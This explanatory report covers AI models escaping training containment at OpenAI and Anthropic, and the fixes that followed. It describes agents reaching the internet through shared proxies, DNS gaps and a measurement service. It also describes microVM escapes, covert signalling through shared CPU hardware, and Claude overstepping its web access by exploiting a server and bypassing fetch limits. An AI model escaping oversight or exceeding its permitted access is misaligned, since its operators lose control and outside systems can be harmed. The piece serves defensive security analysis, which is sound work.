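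These are one company's conditions for its partners, not an official standard, but other organisations could adopt most of them. The simple connection test requires almost no resources. The escape test needs a capable model and a safe place to run it, which most companies don't have.

Neither test can prove that no route exists. OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory server withstood three attempts before agents got through it. A company therefore has to repeat its tests after every change to the proxy, the firewall or any service the clients can contact. It should also repeat them when it starts testing a more capable model.

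### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring every workload in its research containers to run inside a microVM. This requirement doesn't protect the shared services outside the microVM.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes network controls meant to ensure that a single compromised workload or supporting service can't provide internet access by itself. OpenAI also removed some shared services it considered potentially vulnerable.

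The August incident report adds that high-risk workloads are allowed neither direct internet access nor an indirect route through another system, but they can use a service that supplies saved web content. Other research workloads can get live content through that service only if OpenAI approves their case. Separate network controls around the container and the whole cluster enforce these limits. OpenAI reports isolating, restricting or replacing the services that workloads can still contact, but doesn't name a replacement for Artifactory.

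OpenAI says the changes brought "great cost and delays" to its research, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. In mid-August, many workloads had yet to move to the new environment. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring the models used about 20% as much computing power as running them.

Another model escaped containment on 20 September, two months after OpenAI removed Artifactory. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026) attributes the escape to a badly configured DNS server. OpenAI paused its most advanced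 training for 11 days. As with Artifactory, the model reached the internet through a shared service it was allowed to use.

### Training on a saved copy of the web

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, announced an "offline world" for training and evaluating its most advanced models. Models practise searching and browsing on saved copies of real web pages. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese technology report, OpenAI uses this method for all reinforcement learning of its frontier models. The design resembles a read-only package store, with web pages in place of packages, and it has the same problem with freshness, since a model can't practise on a page that nobody saved.

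Some outside connections remain because OpenAI still has to collect measurements and logs and check identities. OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack the new environment, using hundreds of billions of tokens. In one test, agents got a measurement service to contact outside addresses for them, just as earlier agents had used Artifactory. Others combined several flaws to escape from microVMs, or passed signals between separate virtual machines through shared hardware.

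虎嗅网 reports that most of the signalling tests gave agents hints about the method. Some critics thought this made the results less alarming, while others argued that a security test should favour the attacker. The second view makes more sense for a company looking for flaws to fix, but the results don't show how often an agent would find such a method without hints.

OpenAI fixed the problems and added monitoring. It also sent fixes to the Linux kernel and to three open-source projects for isolating programs, so other organisations can benefit from the tests. Constantin reports that OpenAI found no easy escape that its monitors would miss, but expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. The amount of computing used in the test shows serious effort but doesn't give a probability of escape, and OpenAI was testing its own system.

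OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out controls for each stage from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

The 35 seconds don't include the time to notice a problem and decide what to do. In August, OpenAI's targets allowed up to 30 minutes to send an alert after its monitors flagged something, and another 30 minutes for staff to rule out a false alarm or pause the work. A response that used all that time would take about an hour, much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July. But agents can do a lot of damage in an hour, so the automatic stop may matter more than the faster manual one.

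### Anthropic's suspension of live access

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude misused web access that it was supposed to have. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

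Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the incidents it had reported earlier, but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, notes that some of the behaviour occurred during internal use outside tests, which a suspension limited to evaluations doesn't cover.

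An allowlist wouldn't have prevented every case, because a model can misuse a website it is allowed to visit. Saved pages prevent that misuse because their forms don't submit anything to the real site, but they make it harder to measure how well a model handles live websites.

Anthropic had already changed its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and retired some shared internal services. Most of this work began in April, before the July incidents. As part of the wider effort, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. According to Anthropic, the work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. A later review of its internal evaluations found configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to outside systems being compromised.

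### Faster patches or stronger isolation

JFrog drew a different lesson from OpenAI's breach, arguing that "rapid remediation is essential" because AI models can now find unknown flaws. Patching quickly helps against attackers who learn about a flaw from its fix, and a faster upgrade would have protected OpenInfra Europe.

Patching works only if someone finds and reports the flaw, the vendor fixes it, and the owner installs the fix before an attacker exploits the flaw. JFrog published its first advisories of the summer 62 days after OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through Artifactory. For much of that time, even a customer who installed every patch within an hour would have been exposed.

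Isolation can hold even when the proxy has an unreported flaw. It needs a firewall or separate importer that doesn't fail together with the proxy, and people who keep checking it. Suppose agents have a 20% chance of finding a way through a live proxy during a year of testing. Halving that chance through faster patching would leave it at 10%. If the company instead added a firewall that the agents had a 5% chance of getting past, and the two chances were independent, the risk of an escape would fall to 20% × 5%, or 1%.

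Shared credentials can remove much of that benefit. If agents have a 2% chance of stealing a cloud credential that opens both the proxy and the firewall, the total rises to about 3%. All these percentages are invented, since nobody can measure the chance of an unknown flaw with much confidence, but they show why separate administration matters as much as the firewall itself.

JFrog's approach suits a company whose developers have internet access and need new packages every day, but it requires staff who can test and install an update within a day or two, even at a weekend. For a network that has to contain a capable AI model, the read-only store is better if the laboratory can pay for the imports and accept older packages.

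A laboratory with strong isolation still has to install patches, because the software that isolates the agents has flaws too. With a read-only store, an unpatched flaw in the package server no longer gives a client direct access to the internet, so the laboratory has more time to test and install the fix.
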